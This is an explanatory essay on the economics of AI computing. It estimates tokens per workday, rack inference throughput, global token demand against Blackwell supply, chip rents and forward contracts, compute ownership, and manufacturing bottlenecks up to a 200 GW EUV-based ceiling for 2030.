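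The models also used more tokens on problems they could not solve. On the 100 problems that every model failed, GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens than on the 230 that every model solved, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents cannot detect when a problem is too hard for them and so do not stop early.

Suppose a successful attempt takes 1 million tokens and a failed one 1.5 million. If half the attempts succeed, each success comes with one failure on average, so a finished task takes 2.5 million tokens. At a success rate of 90%, it takes about 1.2 million. Better reliability alone could halve the computing needed for a day's work. But attempts that look successful can still be unusable. In the NanoGPT tests, METR judged that only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to accept, which raises the tokens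 per accepted contribution by about 40%. If a second AI system checks the work, its tokens also count towards the total.

Firms also cannot estimate the computing a job needs just from how long it takes a person. Among the problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. Tokens per workday is an average over very different tasks, and a few tasks that use very many tokens can raise it a lot.

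Simple ways of cutting tokens may also raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study that also reviews research on token use, describes a test in which removing 38% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to look for the missing text. With the same model and task, the cost of an accepted software feature varied about 2.5-fold depending on the software around the model.

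How much computing the average workday takes also depends on which work AI takes on. Suppose AI does only routine analysis this year, at 15 million tokens per workday, and next year needs 5 million for the same work. If it also takes on an equal amount of harder work next year, at 60 million tokens per workday, the average rises to about 33 million, even though no task needs more computing than before.

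*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that something like this will hold until the end of 2027, with developers using every efficiency gain to make models more capable while the computing each digital employee needs stays flat. This assumption is too pessimistic for jobs that AI already does well, because an employer can switch to a small, cheap model once one is good enough. It is more plausible for jobs that AI can't do yet, since new abilities usually arrive first in the largest and most expensive models.

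## How many tokens existing chips can produce, and whether demand exceeds that

One rack of AI chips can generate anywhere from about a thousand to hundreds of thousands of tokens a second, depending on how many people use it at once and how much text the model processes before it answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI used the arithmetic and memory speeds of the newest chips to calculate how many tokens they could produce, and compared the result with apparent global demand.

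### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages, *prefill*, in which the model reads the prompt, and *decoding*, in which it writes the answer. During prefill, the model stores intermediate results for every token in a *KV cache*. During decoding, the chips have to fetch the model's weights and the user's KV cache from memory for each new token.

Epoch AI worked through these stages for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In the basic case, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

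Kimi uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, each token takes 64 billion operations, and the rack can do 7.2 × 10^17 a second in 4-bit arithmetic. Reading 8,000 tokens therefore takes about 0.7 milliseconds, and computing attention raises this to about 1 millisecond per user. Moving data adds little time per user, because the rack fetches the weights once, in 0.9 milliseconds, and uses them for every token of every prompt.

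Writing a thousand tokens, by contrast, takes 868 milliseconds of fetching weights, whether one user is waiting or a hundred. The rack also reads each user's own KV cache, about 280 megabytes, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. With B users at once, the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
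| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Both | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

Operators overlap the two stages by having the rack read the next group's prompts while it writes answers for the current one, a technique known as *chunked prefill*. The total time is then the longer of the two sums:

time for B users = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

Putting different numbers of users into the formula gives:

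| Users at once | Time (milliseconds) | Rack's output (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 870 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 667,000 | 333 |

A hundred users take only 6% longer than one, because they share the cost of fetching the weights. The gain from sharing ends at about 870 users. From there on arithmetic is the limit, and extra users only slow each other down. (For the arithmetic of writing, the article gives 0.3 × B in one place and 0.5 × B in the final formula. With 0.3, the crossover would come at nearly 1,100 users and the rack's maximum would be about 770,000 tokens a second.)

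The crossover happens with fewer users when prompts are longer, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt length, while the amount of data to move grows only in proportion to the length. With 25,000-token prompts, a rack reaches its maximum at about 130 users.

Most large providers probably also use *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Each correct prediction saves one read of the large model's weights from memory. According to Epoch AI, this triples generation speed at a given number of users and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. It doesn't help a rack that is already using all its arithmetic capacity.

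### What real racks achieve

Those times assume that chips run at their full rated speeds with no added delay. Epoch AI corrected them by fitting three numbers to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference benchmarks. K2.5 appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and each writing step takes an extra 5 milliseconds. These corrections lower the rack's estimated output at short context from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to about 400,000.

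That drop almost exactly matches the loss in arithmetic speed, because slow memory does not limit a full rack. But slow memory does increase the number of users needed to fill one. With the two corrected speeds in the formula, the crossover moves from about 870 users to about 4,500, although speculative decoding would lower it. A provider with a few hundred users at a time would get far less than 400,000 tokens a second from each rack.

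The figure of 400,000 is also an extrapolation, because the benchmark runs with the highest output used systems much smaller than a full 72-chip rack. The uncorrected formulas overestimated the benchmark results five-fold on average, though by less in the runs with high output.

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold enough chips for about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the faster GB300. Epoch AI estimated what all of them could write together. Adding the input, at 8, 25 or 128 tokens for every token written, gives the last column:

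| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold between the top row and the bottom, mostly because the model reads 16 times as much for each token it writes. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes mainly from attention, which makes each token of a long prompt take more computation to read.

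### How far the totals are from real capacity

The totals cover only these chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The older chips would add fewer tokens than their share of capacity suggests, because their memory is slower and many cannot do 4-bit arithmetic.

Other assumptions make the totals too high. One is that every rack runs inference, whereas OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025. Another is that the racks run at full load around the clock. Demand varies through the day, so a provider needs spare racks for the busiest hour. In its earlier estimate of OpenAI's digital workers, Epoch AI assumed that chips serving real users reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed, compared with 65% in the benchmarks.

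The choice of model matters as much. When Epoch AI made its estimate, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model, about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch guessed that OpenAI keeps half of its price as margin while Kimi's developer sells almost at cost, which would make a GPT-5.5 token about 3.75 times as expensive to produce as a Kimi token.

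Epoch's simplifying assumption that every request is a single exchange lowers the long-context figure, because it has the chips process all 128,000 input tokens afresh for every 1,000 they write. Agents mostly resend a history that the provider has already processed. At SemiAnalysis, more than 90% of agents' input came from the cache. With that much caching, the total of 500 million could be several times higher, provided that operators have somewhere to store the caches between steps.

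### How many tokens the world wants

Nobody publishes a count of the tokens people would buy at a given price. Epoch AI used four substitutes. The table converts each to output tokens per second, the unit of the supply totals:

| Measure of demand | Assumed input per output token | Output tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's services | 8 | 130 million |
| All providers, from the newsletter Exponential View | 8 | 560 million |
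| Every engineer who uses AI daily, at Meta's rate | 25 | 160 million |
| Every engineer who uses AI daily, at Apple's limit, on Kimi K2.6 | 25 | 4 billion |

Google reported 1.2 billion tokens a second, very probably counting both input and output. Many are used for the summaries at the top of search results, which a small model can write, so they need much less computing than the same number of tokens from an agent. Exponential View estimated 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, adding together tokens from models of every size.

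For the last two rows, Epoch took token use per person at a single company and multiplied it by the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI every day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per person per day, but that average includes people who are not engineers and may use little AI. Apple lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 or 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7, but few may reach that limit.

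On these numbers, world demand was far below what the Blackwell racks could produce. Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens a second, which includes input, is 3% to 8% of the 65 to 180 billion in the last column of the supply table. Only the Apple row comes close to a supply total, and it exceeds supply only if all the engineers work with very long prompts.

The surplus shrinks quickly under more realistic assumptions. The 180 billion tokens a second at short context falls to 11 billion, about twice the demand, if half the capacity goes to research and training, the chips run at 30% of peak instead of 65%, and each token takes 3.75 times as much computation as Kimi's. At 5% of peak, it falls below 2 billion, and demand would already exceed supply. Counting the chips outside the Blackwell racks would raise both figures, as would allowing for the tokens that come from small models. Comparing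 levels therefore cannot settle whether demand exceeds supply, because reasonable assumptions give either answer.

### Whether demand is growing faster

The comparison of growth rates looks clearer, and suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. For a fixed model and prompt length, Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Total arithmetic speed is growing at that rate and total memory speed at 4.1-fold, and the slower of the two limits growth in capacity in the long run. Token volumes at Google, and across all providers, grew about tenfold in a year. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year, so demand would catch up with capacity twice its size in about eight months.

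Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave a newer and higher figure in November 2026. She said that OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's earnings call, adds that the number had grown 3.5-fold in the last three months. But OpenRouter also grows when customers move to it from other services, and Nvidia has an incentive to pick the fastest-growing example.

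The main weakness of the comparison is that supply growth is measured for a fixed model, while demand growth covers whatever models people use. Some of the new tokens come from smaller models, and people buy more when prices fall. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability has been falling to about a third of its previous level each year. If the computing needed for the average token fell at the same rate, a tenfold rise in tokens would take only 3.3 times as much computing, almost exactly matching the 3.4-fold growth in supply. It probably has not fallen that fast, because many users move to the best model as soon as it comes out and agents send longer and longer prompts. So demand for computing has probably grown faster than supply, though by much less than the tenfold and 3.4-fold figures suggest.

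Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. It expected tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon.

### What buyers pay for a chip-hour

Companies that need computing bid against each other for the same chips, so rents should show scarcity sooner than token estimates do. An H100 cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by April 2026, according to the investment site Parameter, although rents for an old chip normally fall as better ones arrive. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a large group of chips to "trying to buy drugs". SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells rental price data and helps AI developers find chips. But in May Epoch AI also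 reported that rents had risen, by about 30% since the start of the year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

Rents then dropped, according to *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a later essay for Citadel Securities' clients that used prices from the prediction market Kalshi. The H100's rent fell 41% between its peak in May and its low in June. By mid-August it had risen 20% from that low but was still about 29% below the peak. The B200, a newer Blackwell chip, rented for $6.17 an hour in August, more than in May, so only the older chips had become less scarce.

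Rents rose again in the autumn. On the data firm Ornn's index, the rent for a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report of 4 December. SemiAnalysis's index rose only modestly over the same period. Kress told investors that some customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch. The typical increase on Hopper renewals may have been much smaller, since "up to twice" describes only the largest.

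The level of chip rents is more informative than the changes in them. According to 中财网, a cloud company earns back what it paid for its chips in about nine months. Chips work for several years, so rents were far above the cost of providing the chips. Competition would normally bring rents down, but that requires more chips in working data centres.

### What long contracts imply about future scarcity

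Companies can rent a chip for a day or for five years. The prices for different periods form a *forward curve*, which shows how long traders expect a shortage to last. When immediate use costs more per hour than a long contract, the market is in *backwardation*.

In April 2026, some buyers paid more than the current rate to reserve chips for later, according to the first forward curve from the data firm Silicon Data (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These buyers expected the shortage to last or get worse. By mid-July, an H100 for immediate use cost about 13% more than one on a 36-month contract, and a B200 about 8% more, according to Flight.

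Immediate use can cost more than a three-year contract even when buyers don't expect a glut, because chips lose value as they age. New AI chips have offered about 30% more computing for the money each year. If H100 rents fell to match, the average rent over three years would be about 31% below the current rent, and immediate use would cost about 45% more than a three-year contract. The actual gap in July was 13%, so buyers and sellers still expected old chips to hold their value unusually well.

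Contracts from later in the year give a different impression. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared prices per megawatt of data-centre capacity:

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year |
| --- | --- |
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 to $50 million (an estimate by HSBC) |
| Three years | More than $20 million |
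| Five years | $9.7 to $18.7 million |

At 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, $40 million a year per megawatt is about $7 per chip-hour, while the five-year contracts work out at $1.70 to $3.20. Buyers who needed chips at once paid two to four times as much as those who committed for five years. Some of the long contracts may date from before rents rose, and a cloud company will accept a lower price in return for guaranteed income. Still, a cloud company confident of earning $40 million a megawatt each year for five years would be unlikely to sign for less than half that.

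### Signs of a surplus

Several reports from the end of November 2026 describe chips that lacked customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had committed to.

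According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), SpaceX, which rents out part of its data centres, lowered its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Anthropic returned some chips, and American curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may also have freed some capacity for others.

These reports are hard to reconcile with an index that rose by 40% in three months. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the glut appeared only in the last few weeks of that period. 中财网 attributed a small, one-off dip in the on-demand market to the change in regulation and found rents otherwise stable on three separate indexes. SpaceX had also been charging high prices. If they are per chip-hour, as seems likely, its reduced price is still above Ornn's $8.92 for a B200. The market was therefore still tight in early December, but some sellers had to look for buyers, and another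 fall in rents like June's would not be surprising.

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, 110% more than a year before. These sales reflect what cloud companies expect to rent out, which could be wrong, so they do not settle whether demand for tokens exceeds what existing chips can produce. Nvidia also supports its customers' projects with guarantees of up to $118 billion, so part of the demand for its chips depends on its own credit.

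### Why tokens became cheaper while chips became dearer

Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, although a shortage of computing should raise them. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributed the fall to cheaper open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chip rents can rise while token prices fall if each chip produces more tokens or providers accept less profit. If a provider's rent rises by 40% while its token price falls by 60%, it has to get 3.5 times as many tokens out of each chip-hour to keep the same margin. Better software and newer chips have brought gains of that size, but seldom within half a year. Phillips argued that providing AI cost more than customers paid, and that the gap was widening. If so, some of the fall in token prices would be a subsidy from the providers' investors, which cannot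 last.

The price measure, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, also has a weakness. It is a blended rate across the most advanced models and open ones. Flight described it as weighted by usage, so it falls when customers switch to a cheaper model, even if no provider changes a price. He added that the index's fall was increasingly explained by declining costs among closed models. At least up to August, this counts against Epoch AI's forecast that tokens from large models would become more expensive.

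The rise in chip rents matters little for AI labour as long as token prices keep falling. Even if token prices returned to their early 2026 level, the tokens needed to do an analyst's daily work would cost about $15, compared with $400 for the analyst.

### Quotas and budgets

Providers can respond to a shortage by raising prices, but many people pay a fixed monthly fee for AI, and the main providers have mostly kept those fees unchanged. When demand from subscribers exceeds capacity, a provider has to limit use instead. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. In November, 东方财富网 carried a headline linking tight computing supply to usage caps at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

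Quotas are direct evidence that people wanted more tokens than a provider could or would supply at the price they paid, but weaker evidence of a worldwide shortage. A peak-hour limit means capacity runs out for part of the day, and the same chips may be partly idle at night. A provider may also use limits to push heavy users towards a more expensive plan.

Corporate budgets show what happens where customers pay for each token. Uber had used up its AI budget by April 2026, and by July the heaviest users were still spending more. Flight analysed payment data from more than 70,000 customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses:

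| Firms, by AI spending per employee | Rise in spending in July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 49% |
| Top 10% | 25% |
| Median | 9% |

Token prices fell by 40% between the end of June and mid-August. If the whole fall had come in July, a 49% rise in spending would have bought about 2.5 times as many tokens. Flight took this as tentative evidence that demand is *elastic*, meaning that when prices fall, customers buy so much more that their total spending rises. If so, cheaper tokens make the chip shortage worse. In April he had argued that the cost of computing would hold back the replacement of workers, but the July figures suggest that companies respond to cheaper AI by using far more of it.

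One month of data is weak evidence, and by November the pattern had changed. Phillips reported that token use was still surging but spending had slowed sharply. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told him that the companies that used AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because they had found that a fairly cheap model could do much of the work. If spending stops growing while tokens become cheaper, customers still get more AI labour each month, but their payments no longer finance a rapid expansion of supply.

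Spending is also very uneven. Between October 2023 and July 2026, monthly AI spending per employee rose by $6,542 in the top 1% of Ramp's customers and by $9.63 at the median. If the median firm spent a tenth as much per employee as the top 1%, demand would grow enormously, but it may not have enough work for AI agents to use that many tokens.

### Who has the computing

A shortage for AI developers need not be a shortage for the world, because they use only a minority of its AI chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running:

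| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

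Together they had about 38%. This was probably a minority, but if chips take six months to install instead of three, only 12 million were running and the share was 51%. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to those developers' models. Epoch AI thought these might add up to another 5% of the world total.

Google and Meta are examples of where the rest goes. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, and about half of that went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use its Gemini models. DeepMind shared the other half with systems such as video recommendation. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half its chips for advanced AI and half for choosing posts and advertisements. These chips are busy and earn their owners a great deal of money.

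So the minority share means that AI developers can get more chips by outbidding other users, not that capacity was unused. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. SpaceX had built the site for its own AI models, and the deal moved the chips to a developer with more customers without adding to the world's stock.

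Anthropic could afford this because its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Rising rents move chips from uses such as recommending videos to AI agents, if the agents' users will pay more for them. AI labour can therefore grow rapidly even when rents are high, as long as there are lower-value uses to displace.

Ownership could slow this movement. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and depend on contracts with these companies, two of which also compete with them in AI. Google can keep its chips for its own models, and a customer with a five-year contract has no reason to leave early unless someone pays it to. The number of chips developers can obtain this way also depends on their revenue,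 which cannot keep tripling every three months.

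## How fast chip production can grow

Once AI developers have outbid other users for the existing chips, they depend on factories making more. Production has four main steps, and the scarcest one has changed over time:

| Step | Main producers | Time to add capacity | The limit in 2023? | In 2024 and 2025? | In 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography (EUV tools) | ASML | Years; output may rise 30% a year to 2028 | No | No | Not yet |
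| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, ahead of Samsung and Intel | Two to three years | No | Tight by late 2025 | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About two years | No | Tight by late 2025 | Yes |
| Packaging | TSMC, with Amkor, ASE and Intel | Less than for wafers | Yes | Yes at first, then power | Disputed |

Much of this history comes from SemiAnalysis. Its March 2026 article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) argued that the shortage had moved from packaging and power to silicon, above all to memory and to wafers from N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, made the same case that month in an interview (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). SemiAnalysis sells this research, about 60% to the AI and chip industries and 40% to hedge funds, and both pay for early warning of shortages.

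According to Patel, the shift happened because AI chips could at first take over factory capacity from phones and PCs, which used to make up most of the chip industry. Packaging and power had no such reserve, so they ran short first. By early 2026, Nvidia was the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and little capacity was left to take over. New chip factories also take longer to build than data centres, which can go up in less than a year.

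TSMC's managers also said on their fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck and that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC sells wafers, so it is not neutral either. High chip rents don't show whether chips or powered buildings are the bottleneck, because a shortage of either would raise them.

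### Lithography

A factory prints circuits by shining light through a stencil, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 of these exposures, about 20 of which require an EUV tool.

ASML's tools cost $300 million to $400 million each. In each tool, a laser hits falling droplets of tin to produce light, about 18 mirrors direct it, and the mask and wafer must line up to within a few nanometres. Patel estimates that ASML has more than 10,000 suppliers, and some employ specialists who would take a long time to train. ASML assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months.

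In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026. It planned to make 30% more in 2027, or about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. The company can build all of these in its existing factories, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, described the 2027 figure of 85 as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could deliver.

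Three months later, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply would no longer fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to make more tools, especially from 2028, and had started building a second campus in Eindhoven. Some customers already wanted to order tools for 2029 and 2030.

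Patel had expected EUV tools to become the scarcest input in 2028 or 2029. After Fouquet's statement, it looks possible that some chipmakers will reach that point in 2027. TSMC may be among the last to run short, since its finance chief said in July that the company arranges tools well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion. In 2026, chipmakers' lack of space for more tools was the more pressing problem.

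### Advanced logic wafers

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. It has sold N3 wafers since 2023, at first mainly for phones and PCs. In 2026, the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, moved to N3 at almost the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

TSMC was slow to prepare for the AI building boom, which began in late 2022. Its yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. Making more wafers requires more clean rooms, the nearly dust-free halls that hold the tools, and TSMC had run out of clean-room space. Chiam and colleagues expected its N3 lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for two years.

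In late 2025, by Patel's account, Google asked TSMC for more wafers. It had agreed to sell about a million of its newest TPUs to Anthropic, and then demand for its own Gemini models jumped. TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Patel said he had pieced the story together from supply-chain data.

Moving wafers from phones to AI chips would help only a little. Phone makers were due to get 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If a quarter of those went to AI instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, according to Chiam and colleagues. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes 55,000 N3 wafers, so the extra wafers would be enough for 2 GW.

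New N3 factories will add much more, but most will not be running until 2027 or 2028. The dates below combine an April report from Focus Taiwan with 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call:

| N3 factory | Start of mass production |
| --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned |
| Additional factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
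| Kumamoto, Japan | 2028 |

Mass production starts well before a factory reaches full output. In the meantime, TSMC is converting tools from its 5-nanometre lines to N3. It also expects to double output from its newer 2-nanometre process in 2027, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026), though some of that output will go to phones.

In July, TSMC raised its investment budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In October, it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Analysts expect it to invest about $75 billion on average in 2027, a fifth more than in 2026, according to 张. Much of this money pays for factories that won't produce chips for two years or more.

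TSMC has a reason not to build for every order, because customers' orders can add up to more chips than the market needs. This can happen when two cloud companies both expect to win the same business. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he believed each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of customers' data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but would not rule out a dip before then. In October, he said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

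### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. DRAM makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Prices recovered only in 2025, and the companies started building again a few months later. Patel therefore expected no significant new factories before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung looked for ways to produce more at their existing sites.

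AI chips also need more memory with each generation. Rubin has 50% more HBM per chip than the first Blackwell chips, and Chiam and colleagues expected its successor, Rubin Ultra, to have about four times as much as Rubin. Each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and the version introduced in 2026 takes close to four times as much.

This makes it harder to meet AI's demand for memory by making less for phones and PCs. If sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, they would free up memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. But the wafers used to make that memory would produce only 20% to 27% more HBM, because HBM takes much more area per bit. Chiam and colleagues expected sales to fall by only 10% to 15%, which memory makers had probably already planned for. Patel projected a larger drop in phone sales, from 1.1 billion to 800 million in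 2026, or 27%.

Memory makers also have less reason to switch production to HBM, because as ordinary DRAM became scarce, its profit margins rose to about the level of HBM's. Chip companies will probably have to pay more for HBM to get more of it in 2027. Using ordinary DRAM instead would save wafers, but it moves at most about a twentieth as much data per second along the same length of chip edge, so the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

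ASML's sales forecast suggests that memory makers have started to respond. In July, the company expected sales of its systems to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with just over 25% for advanced logic. Fouquet said memory companies were adding capacity in 2026 and planned several very large factories, which would open in phases over the coming years. He gave no figures for their output in 2027 or 2028.

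### Packaging

Most AI chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS, which was the bottleneck in 2023. Packaging is much simpler than making wafers, so producers could expand it faster.

SemiAnalysis and TSMC disagree on whether packaging is still a limit. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis described packaging as tight but easing, because TSMC can pass work on to ASE and Amkor, and Amazon and Google had begun to use a competing method from Intel. But in July, TSMC's Wei said that the company's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and welcomed Intel's alternative.

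Both could be right. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match its supply of N3 wafers, since any extra would be useless. That leaves little spare capacity at either step, so a delay in either one holds up finished chips. Wei's statement is more recent and he knows his own factories, so packaging was probably still a limit for some customers in mid-2026, but it is unlikely to remain one for as long as wafers or memory.

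### A ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

In the interview, Patel worked out how many AI chips the world's EUV tools could make by 2030, measured by the data-centre power needed to run them. He started from a gigawatt of Rubin capacity:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV exposures on 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 wafers × 20 | 1.1 million |
| EUV exposures on other wafers | 6,000 5-nanometre and 170,000 memory wafers, about 5 each | 0.9 million |
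| Exposures per tool per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | 590,000 |
| Tools per gigawatt made each year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |
| Tools at the end of 2030 | 250 to 300 now, plus about 430 new ones | About 700 |
| Ceiling | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 GW a year |

The average of 5 exposures on the other wafers follows from Patel's total of 2 million. He assumed that ASML would make 70 new tools in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030.

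Two hundred gigawatts is nearly seven times the power that all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would need. Patel pointed out that OpenAI's hope of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030 would take only about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts. Money for EUV tools is not the obstacle, since $1.2 billion of them supports about $50 billion of data centres each year.

200 GW is slightly too high as a forecast for 2030, even on Patel's assumptions, because tools that arrive during the year can't make a full year's worth of chips. The roughly 600 tools in place at the start of 2030 could make about 170 GW of chips that year.

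A more serious problem is that the calculation gives every EUV tool to AI, as Patel acknowledged. If phones, PCs and other products kept half the capacity, the ceiling would be 100 GW. How much they will keep is uncertain. N3 wafers are moving to AI quickly, but people will still want phones, and some phone makers are moving to the 2-nanometre process, which also needs EUV.

More tools from ASML would raise the ceiling, but only slowly. Patel thought even a very aggressive expansion would bring output to little more than 100 tools a year by the end of the decade. Four months later, ASML was looking into producing 110 in 2028. If it delivers those and stays at 110 a year, there will be about 755 tools at the end of 2030, enough for 216 GW. That is only 8% more than Patel's ceiling, because the installed tools and earlier deliveries make up most of the total.

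Better tools may matter as much as additional ones. For simplicity, Patel left improvements in tool speed out of his calculation. Dassen said that ASML would ship 30% more tools in 2027 than in 2026, and that these would add about 45% more wafer capacity, which implies that each new tool would be about 12% more productive. If new tools kept improving at that rate, the ceiling for 2030 would rise to about 255 GW, and upgrades to older tools would raise it further.

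Changes in chip design could raise or lower the ceiling. If a gigawatt of chips needed twice as much memory, making it would take about 2.9 million exposures, and Patel's 700 tools could make only 140 GW. Designers are working on 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically and would need far fewer EUV exposures per bit, but Patel doesn't expect it before the end of the decade.

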